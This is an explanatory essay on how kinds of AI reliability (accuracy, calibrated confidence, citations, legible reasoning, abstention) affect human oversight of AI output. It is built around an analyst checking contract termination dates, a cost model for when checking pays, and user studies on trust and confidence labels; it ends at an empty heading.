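# Which kinds of AI reliability help people oversee AI, and which let it work alone

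## Oversight, autonomy and the kinds of reliability

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text to produce new text, such as answers, summaries, code and instructions to other software. Companies use these models in assistants and agents, and the same model can serve as either. In an assistant, a person reads the model's answer and decides what to do with it. In an agent, software connects the model's output to tools, so the output directly triggers actions such as sending an email, running a command or changing a database.

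In Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, the same model can work with or without a person approving each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a user presses Shift+Tab to switch between approving actions one by one and "auto mode", in which an automated check lets safe actions run and blocks risky ones. A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes in either mode, so people who review its work would have less to correct, and people who would rather not review it could more easily justify skipping the review. A general gain in accuracy therefore helps both uses, and which one it helps more depends on what kind of reliability has improved.

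### Who acts on the output

Human oversight is a person's ability to judge an AI system's output or action and to correct or stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also defines oversight in terms of monitoring and intervening, and adds that someone has to assign the job deliberately. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four things a person needs to do it well: causal power (an available action that would avert the harm), epistemic access (knowing what to do and when), self-control and fitting intentions. An overseer who has a stop button but doesn't know when to press it has causal power without epistemic access. Reliability mostly affects epistemic access, because it changes what the overseer can find out. The overseer's authority to act comes from their employer and sometimes from the law, as with the EU's requirement of human oversight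 for high-risk AI systems.

Autonomy is the degree to which a system's output takes effect without a person judging it first. Engineers have graded it for decades, from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely controlled undersea machines, through the levels of driving automation, to recent scales for AI agents (*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, 2026). In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They describe how one agent, with the same model, tools and request, would work at each level. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help, whereas an observer only watches. They argue that autonomy is a design decision developers can make separately from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it has to consult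 its user before each action, and a mediocre one can have a lot of autonomy on simple tasks.

Some scales measure autonomy by the user's role, but *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also lists scales based on the agent's role and others based on its task performance. A scale based on task performance would be awkward here because it would make autonomy rise with accuracy by definition, and whether that happens in practice is an empirical question.

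Assistance means that a person judges each output before it takes effect, and automation means that outputs take effect without that judgement. Many real uses fall between the two. In selective automation, for example, a company may let high-confidence outputs through and send only the rest to a person.

A person's approval is not enough to make an AI system's work count as assistance. As Lumbroso (2026) points out in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, someone who understands nothing about an output can still approve it. Figures from Anthropic suggest that this happens. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom met one clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session, the testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. These figures are not neutral, since most everyday prompts are probably harmless, the testers were not working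 on their own code, and Anthropic published the numbers to justify showing fewer prompts. But users also rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. One reading is that people do use their judgment when they are shown something they can assess.

### A thousand contracts

An analyst might ask a model for the termination dates in 1,000 contracts. If she reads the list, checks whatever seems doubtful and only then enters the dates in her company's calendar, the model is assisting her. If the same request produces the same list, but the model writes the dates directly to the calendar and the calendar sends out the notices, she has automated the task.

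This is close to what legal software already does. In a comparison reported in LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First of Its Kind Benchmark Study* (2025), AI tools collectively beat a control group of lawyers at extracting data from documents. *A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested five general-purpose models on extracting 26 items, including end dates, from 24 public contracts. On end dates, the models' F1 scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.83. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of existing answers it finds. The cost was 15 to 46 cents per contract, or roughly $150 to $460 for the analyst's thousand contracts. The scores are rough because the sample is small and the scoring did not convert between date formats. The researchers also work for Onit, which was testing its own model against the other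 five.

There are at least five ways in which a system could do this job reliably.

A system could be reliable simply by being right often. The task success rate is the share of tasks it completes correctly, regardless of how certain it says it is. If 900 of the 1,000 dates are right, the rate is 90%, and the analyst knows how many errors to expect but not where they are. The rate is a coarse summary of an agent's reliability, which researchers at Princeton have divided into finer components.

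The system could also tell the user, in words or numbers, how likely each answer is to be right, such as 95% for one contract and 60% for another. This is called expressed uncertainty. The numbers need calibration, meaning that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct. They also need discrimination, which is how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A system that gave 90% confidence to each of the thousand dates, and got 900 right, would have perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its confidence would not help the analyst choose which rows to open.

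Next to each date, the system could show her the clause it relied on, as Lincoln and her co-workers required of every model they tested. The reliability that matters then is citation support, which means that the cited source says what the answer claims it says. Dates suit this kind of check. Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026), in *LegalHalluLens*, observe that a claim such as "the agreement terminates on December 31, 2024" can be checked by comparing two strings of text, whereas a duty to indemnify has exceptions, a scope and a starting date that must all be extracted correctly. The four models they tested also did worse on obligations. Under strict grading by another model, 65 to 74% of the obligations they extracted contained errors, compared with 29 to 35% of the dates and other time-related terms.

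Some contracts give no end date to quote. They run for three years from signature and renew unless somebody objects, so the system has to work out the date. Legible reasoning helps here, such as "signed on 1 March 2024, three-year term, no renewal on file, so it ends on 28 February 2027". Lumbroso distinguishes three grades of reasons. They are legible if a third party can read them, contestable if they include what would overturn them ("a renewal letter would add a year"), and verifiable if someone can test them against what the system did. To test them, the analyst might change the term to five years in a copy of the contract and check whether the system's end date moves by two years.

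Finally, the system could abstain, which means declining to answer because it lacks the knowledge or confidence, rather than because a policy forbids it. Abstention is the right response when an amendment is missing from the file or a scan is illegible. A related failure is to supply a date when the contract has none. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (Tekin, 2026) examined a contract-reading model on 102 test contracts, 24 of which had no expiration date. Across 41 types of clause, the model returned at least one passage for 1,335 of the 2,938 questions that had no answer in the contract, or 45.4%. The model is small and of an older type, and its settings favoured finding every relevant passage over abstaining, so the figure does not show how current systems perform. Abstaining can also be a mistake. For one rare type of clause, the model never returned anything, which was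 correct for every contract without the clause but missed all five relevant passages in the only contract that had it.

### Equally accurate, unequally checkable

Suppose two systems each get 900 of the 1,000 dates right. The first system's errors are easy to see, because the wrong date either differs from the one in the clause quoted beside it or falls before the contract began. The second system takes the date from the original agreement and misses a later amendment, in another folder, that extended it. Its errors are harder to see because the quoted clause is genuine and matches the date.

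Suppose the analyst compares every date with its quotation, and catches and corrects 90 of the 100 visible errors but only 5 of the 100 that lie in the missing amendments. The calendar with the visible errors is then 99% right, and the other is 90.5% right. These numbers are invented, but an experimenter can measure the detection rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that a person recognises as wrong when checking them. If nobody checks, each calendar has 100 wrong dates. A company that plans to automate the work can therefore compare the two systems on success rate alone, but one that plans to keep the analyst also needs to know the detection rate for each.

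Real systems with similar scores do make different errors. In Yadav and Gurugubelli's tests on 510 contracts, Gemini 3 Flash was right about whether a given clause was present 85.6% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 89.0% of the time. When the contract lacked the clause, Gemini reported one anyway in 19.1% of cases and Llama in 7.7%. When the clause was there, Gemini missed it in 4.5% of cases and Llama in 18.0%. A reviewer can look up an invented clause, but a missed one leaves an empty cell, so she would have to read the contract to discover the mistake. It seems fair to infer that reviewers would catch more of Gemini's errors than of Llama's, although the experiment did not include human reviewers.

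Other errors cannot be detected from the output alone. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, describe a Deloitte report, published by the Australian government, that contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment. The fabrication came to light only after a university researcher alerted the media. *The Ineliminable Anchor* argues that a reader who has only the document sees the same words whether or not the source is real, so someone has to check the source. Whether a reader can detect an error therefore depends partly on the output and partly on what else the reader can consult.

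### Trust

Reliability is a property of the system. *LLM or Human?* (2026) quotes a common definition of trust as the user's "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the user's behaviour, so the analyst may distrust the list and still rely on it by pasting it into the calendar late on a Friday. Overreliance means accepting a wrong AI answer, and appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

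People can come to trust a model more without it becoming more reliable. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), each participant saw eight difficult exam problems, four with a right answer from the model and four with a wrong one. People who saw only the answers judged 57% of them to be correct, compared with 66% among people who also read an explanation arguing for each answer. Each group had only 25 people. Those who read the explanations also judged somewhat more accurately (58% of their verdicts were right, against 54%), so their extra trust was not entirely misplaced,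 but they still trusted the answers well beyond what was warranted, since half were wrong.

Citations can affect people's impressions in a similar way. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), participants rated a chatbot's statements as more accurate and more reliable when citations or code accompanied them. These higher ratings are reassuring if participants opened the citations and found that they held up, but less so if the mere presence of citations raised the ratings. *Trust Me on This* (2026), a user study of answers that a system composes from retrieved documents, also found that people's trust did not always match the quality of the answers.

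People can trust an agent more and still oversee it, however. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises a study by Anthropic of millions of interactions. Experienced users moved towards letting the agent proceed without approving each action, but they also interrupted it more often when something looked unusual. They seem to have become better at noticing when to step in.

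Anyone who builds, buys or regulates these systems faces two questions. The first is which of the five properties mainly help a person judge an output, and which mainly make judging seem unnecessary. A quoted clause beside each date could do either, depending on whether the analyst reads it. The second is whether users and organisations ask and pay for properties that support checking, or just for fewer errors. The analyst's employer may well prefer a system that makes fewer errors to one that is easier to check, if a list that is 95% right without her costs less than one that is 99% right with her.

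## When checking an AI answer is worth the cost

Every contract the analyst opens costs her employer money, and most of the dates she checks are right. Whether checking is worth the cost depends on four quantities: the probability that an answer is wrong (q), the cost of checking it (c), the detection rate (d) and the loss from an uncaught error (L).

If the company accepts an answer unchecked, its expected cost is qL. If the analyst checks the answer, the company pays c whatever she finds. She catches a wrong answer with probability d, and the errors she misses still do their damage, so the expected cost of checking is c + (1 − d)qL. Checking is cheaper than accepting when c is less than dqL, or equivalently when

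q > c / (dL).

The right-hand side is a threshold. Someone who only wants to minimise expected cost should check answers whose error probability is above it and accept the rest unchecked. The threshold is lower when checks take less effort, when they catch more errors, and when errors do more harm.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives nearly the same condition for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Lonkar uses a fixed probability that a field is still wrong after review, and replacing that with (1 − d)q gives the rule above. The condition implies that no single confidence cut-off suits every field. A payment amount may be worth checking at an error probability that would be tolerable in a free-text description.

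### The thousand dates again

The following numbers are invented for illustration. The model returns 1,000 dates, 10% of them wrong. An uncaught error costs $100, a check costs $12, and the analyst catches 80% of the errors she looks at. Checking is worth the cost only when the error rate is above a threshold of 12 / (0.8 × 100), or 15%. At 10%, the company should check nothing and accept a loss of $10,000. Checking everything would cost $14,000, with $12,000 for the analyst's time and $2,000 for the 20 errors she would miss.

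Each row below changes one property of that system and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Cheapest response | Where the money goes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accept everything | 100 errors | $10,000 |
| Confidence separates 800 answers with 2.5% errors from 200 with 40% | Check the 200 | 20 errors in the 800 ($2,000), 200 checks ($2,400), 16 missed errors ($1,600) | $6,000 |
| Citations cut the cost of a check to $5 | Check everything | 1,000 checks ($5,000), 20 missed errors ($2,000) | $7,000 |
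| Legible reasoning cuts it to $9 and raises detection to 95% | Check everything | 1,000 checks ($9,000), 5 missed errors ($500) | $9,500 |
| The system abstains on the 200 doubtful answers | Do those by hand, correctly, at $25 each | 200 done by hand ($5,000), 20 errors in the 800 ($2,000) | $7,000 |
| Half as many errors | Accept everything | 50 errors | $5,000 |

The $4,000 saving here comes entirely from discrimination, because the AI's confidence only helps the analyst choose which answers to check. It doesn't reduce the number of errors or the cost of each check.

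Abstention withholds the same 200 answers and costs $1,000 more, because the analyst has to do those tasks from scratch at $25 each. Checking an answer instead would cost $20, made up of $12 for the check and an expected $8 for errors she misses, so the withheld answers were worth having even though 40% of them were wrong. The analyst has the same three options that *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) gives its simulated users: solve the task alone, accept the AI's answer, or use the answer and verify it. At these prices, she should accept an answer when its probability of error is below 15%, check it between 15% and 65%, and do the task herself above 65%. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves a similar result for a cheap score combined with an expensive, reliable check. Wherever the expensive check is worth using at all, the best policy is to accept above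 an upper cut-off score, reject below a lower one, and use the expensive check in between.

Legible reasoning does poorly in the table because $9 is a lot to spend checking an answer that is probably right. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives the general condition for moving up to a more expensive check, which is that the extra cost must be smaller than the expected loss from the extra errors it catches. Reading the reasoning costs $4 more than opening a citation and catches another 15% of errors, so the extra cost is justified only when the probability of error exceeds about 27%. Reading the reasoning is therefore worthwhile for the 200 doubtful dates but not for the average date.

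### Why a buyer might prefer accuracy

Halving the errors gives the lowest total in the table, and nobody has to check anything. A careful, well-informed company that minimises expected loss could therefore choose accuracy over every aid to checking. It would then have no use for citations, because at a 5% error rate even a $5 check costs more than it saves. That check is worth its cost only when the error rate is above 6.25%.

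The ranking depends on the numbers. Confidence and citations together would bring the cost down to $4,600, slightly below that of the more accurate system. But accuracy can reduce the value of the other properties in other cases too. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) studies a user who must decide whether to rely on a model that is strong on some tasks and weak on others that look similar. If the model is too unreliable to adopt blindly, accuracy and a signal of where it is reliable are complements, because the signal lets the user keep the good answers and a better model supplies more of them. Once the model is good enough to adopt blindly, they become substitutes, and each improvement in accuracy reduces the signal's value. Similarly, in the contract example, halving the error rate in both groups of answers, to 1.25% and 20%, would reduce the savings from sorting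 them from $4,000 to $800.

The rule also implies that checking can stop abruptly. With citations at $5, an analyst who thinks 7% of the dates are wrong should check all thousand, and one who thinks 6% are wrong should check none. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) finds similar jumps in a richer model, where workers choose how much effort to put into verification and each extra unit of effort catches fewer errors than the last. A worker who becomes slightly better at verifying can switch from doing the task herself to delegating it and checking the result. If she is slightly less efficient at the task, she may switch to delegating it without checking.

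### Do people respond to the cost of checking?

Experiments suggest that people's behaviour shifts in roughly the directions the rule implies, even though nobody calculates c/(dL) before accepting an answer. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that overreliance is partly a strategic choice, with people weighing the effort of engaging with a task against what they gain by getting it right. They tested this in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw an explanation, which was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path ran through a wall.

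The highlighted path made no notable difference to overreliance on the AI in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50. This fits the rule, because checking without the path means solving the maze, so the path saves a lot of work on a hard maze and hardly any on an easy one. Overreliance also fell when explanations were easier to follow, such as a highlighted path instead of a written list of turns, which lowers c. Paying more for a correct answer, which raises L, reduced it too.

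These results may explain why so many earlier experiments found that explanations did not help. If reading the explanation takes as long as doing the task, people have little reason to check. But mazes also make errors easy to find, because anyone who follows a wrong path will reach a wall. The analyst can find an error in a similar way when a date contradicts the clause beside it, but not when the problem is an amendment in another folder.

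*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. Showing how the AI reached its answer is otherwise of little use for judging an individual case. Their test is whether the person and the AI together outperform either alone. They list 29 comparisons from published studies, on tasks from predicting reoffending to answering trivia questions. The team outperformed both in all five comparisons where they judged that the explanation allowed verification. It did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well when shown just the AI's answer and confidence score. The pattern is striking, but five is a small number, and Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the studies' results were already known.

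They also doubt that better explanations could fix most of the failures. Checking a path through a maze is much faster than finding one, but no highlighted fact about a defendant proves that he will reoffend. For tasks like predicting reoffending, c stays high however the system presents its answer, and d may stay low. Even when an answer can be checked in principle, an aid may leave most of the work to the person checking it. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research and found that 83% came with released code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records a reader would need to reproduce a run.

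### If the 5% is really 20%

So far the company has known its error rate. Suppose instead that it buys the more accurate system because of a reported error rate of 5%, but the rate on its own contracts is 20%. Using the system without checks would cost $20,000. Checking every answer with the help of citations would cost $9,000, with $5,000 for the checks and $4,000 for the 40 errors they miss.

A rate of 20% is plausible for this kind of work, since Yadav and Gurugubelli's strict grading found a higher one for dates and other time-related terms. Gans gives a more general reason for caution about reported averages. He compares an AI's knowledge to a bridge whose pylons stand alternately 2 and 8 metres apart. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average span they experience is 6.8 metres. In his basic model, users meet twice as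 much error as the typical gap in the AI's knowledge would suggest. How far this applies to a real product depends on how its maker chose the test questions, but buyers can't assume that those questions resemble their own files.

It would be a mistake to apply the rule as though the seller's 5% figure were certain, because checking also insures the company against a higher error rate. If the 5% figure is true, checking everything with citations costs $6,000, which is $1,000 more than accepting everything. If the true rate is 20%, the same policy saves $11,000. Checking is therefore worthwhile if the company thinks there is more than a 1 in 12 chance that the true rate is 20%. This holds even if the company isn't especially risk-averse, because at those odds its expected error rate is already 6.25%, the threshold at which checking breaks even.

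A cheaper policy is to check a sample first. Fifty checks at $5 each cost $250. If the analyst catches 80% of errors, she would expect to find about eight if the true error rate is 20% and about two if it is 5%. If she finds eight, the company can have her check the rest. Citations would still lower the cost, since checking all thousand dates at a 20% error rate costs $9,000 with them and $16,000 without.

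Sampling works less well when the company needs assurance that errors are very rare. Lonkar calculates that showing an error rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 2,995 cases with no errors. That calculation assumes the cases are independent, but contracts drafted from the same template may all go wrong in the same way. A sample also can't reveal errors the analyst has no way to detect, so a low error count might reflect a poor check rather than a good system.

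### When checking is the bottleneck

The few cents that Lincoln and her co-workers paid for a model to read a contract would buy very little of a lawyer's time. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) base a theory of the whole economy on this difference in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that the cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time, so a growing share of work becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. They also think this explains why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first, since people can judge those outputs in seconds. Their theory doesn't estimate how fast either cost is changing. The cost of verification also depends on more than human limits, since a date is quicker to check when the right clause is shown beside it.

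Good discrimination is worth more to a company that is short of reviewers than to one that can hire as many as it likes. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of AI-driven discovery, shows that when verifying a candidate takes far more resources than generating it, the rate of discovery depends mainly on how many candidates people can verify. If the analyst has time to check only 200 contracts, she would catch about 16 errors by picking contracts at random, but 64 if confidence scores single out the 200 doubtful ones.

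Catalini and colleagues' more worrying claim is that deploying unverified systems can be rational for a firm because others bear part of the risk. Suppose the other party to the contract bears $60 of the $100 loss from a wrong date. The company then loses only $40, so under the rule its threshold for a $5 check rises from 6.25% to about 16%. It stops checking and saves $1,800, but the combined cost to both parties rises by $3,000. *AI Debt* (2026) describes the same shift in office work, where judges, teachers, managers and clients end up checking and correcting material that its producers did not.

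The same split can exist inside a company. In Huang and colleagues' model, the worker does the checking, but her employer bears most of the loss from errors. A more capable AI can then make results worse, because workers who are poor at checking delegate tasks they would have done better themselves. Workers who overestimate the AI's accuracy delegate even more. Paying workers for checking that the employer can observe reduces this problem in the model, but how many workers it would affect depends on numbers that Huang and colleagues chose for illustration.

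### Costs and errors missing from the rule

The rule treats c as one number, but checking costs vary between people. According to *Alignment Debt* (2025), slow connections, paywalled sources and expensive mobile data make verification harder in poorer places. The cost can also recur. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) notes that an author structures an argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. If five departments each check the calendar, citations that save $7 a check save $35 in total, but the company paying for the citations may count only the first reader's $7.

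Correcting the errors that the analyst catches can also cost money. The table doesn't include this cost, which is reasonable if the right date is in the quoted clause and she can correct the wrong one as soon as she sees it. If she has to redo each wrong date she catches, at $25 each, the total cost with citations rises from $7,000 to $9,000, and checking is still worthwhile. The total cost with legible reasoning rises to almost $11,900, and the company would do better to accept every date unchecked.

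Checkers also reject some correct answers. If the analyst wrongly "corrected" 1% of the 900 good dates, the new errors would cost $900, more than the $500 advantage of legible reasoning. False alarms matter most where errors are rare, because most of the answers the checker flags will then be correct. For this reason, *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests automated tools for finding false citations, concludes that using language models as checkers is worthwhile in a narrow set of cases, mainly where bad citations are common or where a person reviews the flagged ones afterwards.

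The most doubtful assumption is that the detection rate stays constant. It depends on how people check, and it may drop as errors become rarer and reviewers less vigilant. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, yet overreliance persisted. Some checked the chatbot's claims by asking the same chatbot, which took some effort but provided little independent evidence.

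Huang and colleagues estimate a detection rate from one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7% of cases when working alone and in 39.5% with the AI's help. The AI alone matched them in 36.8%. If the paper's model describes what happened, the clinician detected roughly 9% of the AI's errors and spent about 62% as long verifying the AI as reading a case unaided. These estimates come from one person under a very strict standard of success, and the paper offers them as an illustration of how to fit the model. But with detection that low, the $12 check in the contract example would not pay for itself even if every date were wrong, and a $5 check would do so only if more than half of them were.

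## Calibrated expressed uncertainty

In the contract example, confidence scores cut the company's expected cost from $10,000 to $6,000 by identifying 200 doubtful dates for the analyst to check. That saving depends on how good the scores are and how she responds to them.

### Measuring a confidence score

A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues use in their experiments. The calculation starts by sorting N answers into bins by confidence. Each bin has a gap between its average confidence and its share of right answers, and the ECE is the average of these gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

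ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the set of answers in bin m, conf is their average confidence and acc is the share that are right. Zero is a perfect score. The ECE does not show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident, because it takes the absolute value of each gap between confidence and accuracy.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

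The Brier score combines both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. The table applies the three measures to three invented systems, each of which gets 900 of the thousand dates right.

| System | Confidence it gives | ECE | AUC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
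| Flat | 90% on every date | 0 | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| Sorting | 97.5% on 800 dates with 20 errors, 60% on 200 dates with 80 errors | 0 | 0.83 | 0.068 |
| Sorting but overconfident | 99% on the same 800 dates, 90% on the same 200 | 0.072 | 0.83 | 0.086 |

The flat system from the first section has a calibration error of zero, but its AUC of 0.50 makes it useless to a checker.

The overconfident system has a better Brier score than the flat one, but its usefulness depends on how the analyst chooses which dates to check. Under the rule from the previous section, she should check any date with more than a 15% chance of being wrong. The overconfident system puts that chance at 10% for the 200 doubtful dates, so if she relies on its estimates, she will check nothing and lose the $4,000 saving. If she instead has time for only 200 checks and picks the dates with the lowest confidence scores, the system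 is as useful to her as the calibrated one.

She could also correct the overconfident system herself. If she checks 50 of the dates marked 90%, she should find about 16 errors. Because she misses a fifth of errors, she can estimate that about 20 of the 50 dates are wrong, so 90% from this system means about 60% on her contracts. She couldn't correct the flat system this way, because its scores carry no information about which dates are wrong. Poor calibration is easier for a buyer to fix than poor discrimination.

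### What the model computes and what the reader takes from it

A confidence score can go wrong at three stages: when the model internally measures how likely its answer is, when its output expresses a degree of certainty, and when the user forms an impression.

A language model produces text by assigning probabilities to possible next words or parts of words. For multiple-choice questions with options A to D, Steyvers and colleagues measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to the letter it chose. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its proposed answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". Chatbot users usually see a fluent explanation without either number.

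In the first experiment, 122 people read such explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.75 for PaLM 2 and 0.78 for a small version of GPT-4o. The people's estimates had AUCs between 0.59 and 0.60. Much of what the models' probabilities could have shown about their errors did not reach the readers.

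People also overestimated how often the models were right, though this may partly reflect the choice of questions. The study drew questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63% of them right, and participants may reasonably have expected better. The choice of questions wouldn't explain the poor discrimination, because people could have rated the wrong answers lower than the right ones whatever average they expected. All three models are now old, and newer ones may express uncertainty differently.

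In a second experiment, with 179 people, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence rose with each step, so they understood the wording. It also rose with the length of the explanation. But people who read the long explanations were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.54) than people who saw only a statement of how sure the model was (0.57).

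The phrases in this experiment had no connection to the model's actual confidence. To simulate a system whose phrases do reflect its confidence, the researchers kept only the responses where the two matched: "not sure" for confidence below a lower cut-off, "somewhat sure" for confidence between the lower and upper cut-offs, and "sure" for confidence above the upper one. For these responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more accurately.

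But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful does little to help someone who has no way to find a better one. The analyst is better off because she can check the contract.

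Users can misunderstand numbers too. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29 about confidence labels on a chatbot's answers. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the proportion of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source, and several switched between meanings during the interview. One participant said confidence would help him decide "how much research I should put in myself". Another took high confidence to mean the AI had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Eight interviews are too few to show how common either view is, but the same label could lead one user to check more carefully and another not to check at all.

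Warren and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta at the time, also ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or a drug dose. Those who saw some kind of confidence indicator rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence answers 3.62. The gap between correct and incorrect answers was almost identical, so the indicators affected ratings about as little as correctness did. In one version, high confidence was shown as 85% and low confidence as 30%, so readers who took the numbers literally should have reacted much more strongly. But nobody had to act on the answer, and people may pay more attention when they do.

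### Do people decide better?

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on half the puzzles. People in a pilot study got only about 26% right, close to the 20% expected from guessing, so participants had a lot to gain from good advice.

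On eight puzzles, the confidence labels marked right advice as high confidence and wrong advice as low confidence, and people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. On seven others, the labels were reversed, and accuracy rose by 2 points. Advice on the remaining five was labeled medium confidence.

Misleading labels made two kinds of mistake more common. One is automation bias, which here meant giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. The ratio of these mistakes to cases where people kept their right answer was 0.14 with helpful labels and 0.46 with misleading ones. The other mistake is keeping a wrong answer when the AI's advice is right. The ratio of these mistakes to correct switches rose from 0.54 to 6.29, so people rejected most of the AI's good advice when it was labeled as low confidence.

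Fregosi and colleagues call the helpful labels "calibrated", but their experiment mostly concerns discrimination, which is whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Calibration in the usual sense applies to a set of answers rather than a single one, because a calibrated system should be wrong on 40% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence. The experiment shows that people follow confidence labels, so they do well when the labels track the truth and badly when they don't. The size of the effect is less certain. Everyone saw the puzzles in the same order, with the same advice and label on each, so some of the difference between 20 points and 2 may be due to the puzzles themselves.

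Hedges in ordinary language can also change what people do. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half the questions, and everyone could look things up. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". This group agreed with the AI 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% in the group that saw no hedges, and answered 72.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.9%. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems" had weaker effects in the same direction, but these were not statistically significant.

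The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. The gain in accuracy must have come from how people responded to the hedges. Because half of the AI's answers were wrong, rejecting a few more of them at random would not have improved accuracy. Participants who saw first-person hedges reported relying on their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. Yet they were about as accurate on the unhedged answers as on the hedged ones, which suggests that seeing some hedges made them more careful with all the answers.

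That extra care helped because the AI was so unreliable. People without AI answered 74.2% of the questions correctly, and were faster than the group that saw unhedged answers, so the hedges mainly undid harm the AI had caused. With a system that is right 90% of the time, random hedges would mostly make the analyst check dates that were already correct. Participants who saw first-person hedges were also less inclined to use the system, which gives its seller a reason to leave the hedges out.

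### Can users tell when confidence is misleading?

If people noticed bad confidence scores, they could learn to ignore them. Participants in the puzzle experiment rated advice with helpful labels as slightly more useful than advice with misleading ones, at 2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people may have sensed the mismatch between confidence and correctness. But participants rated high-confidence advice at 2.48 and low-confidence advice at 1.87. How certain the advice seemed therefore affected its perceived usefulness about five times as much as whether that certainty was justified.

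Users generally find it hard to notice when an AI's confidence is miscalibrated. Telling them about the miscalibration helps them detect it, but it can also make them distrust the system so much that they reject its correct advice, and then their decisions do not improve.

Feedback on individual answers has a much clearer effect. Once Warren's participants learned whether the chatbot's answer was correct, their trust depended heavily on its correctness, and the type of indicator they had seen no longer made a significant difference. Most users don't get such feedback promptly. The analyst may not find out that a termination date the model marked 97.5% certain was wrong until the other party objects a year later.

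### When a signal takes the place of checking

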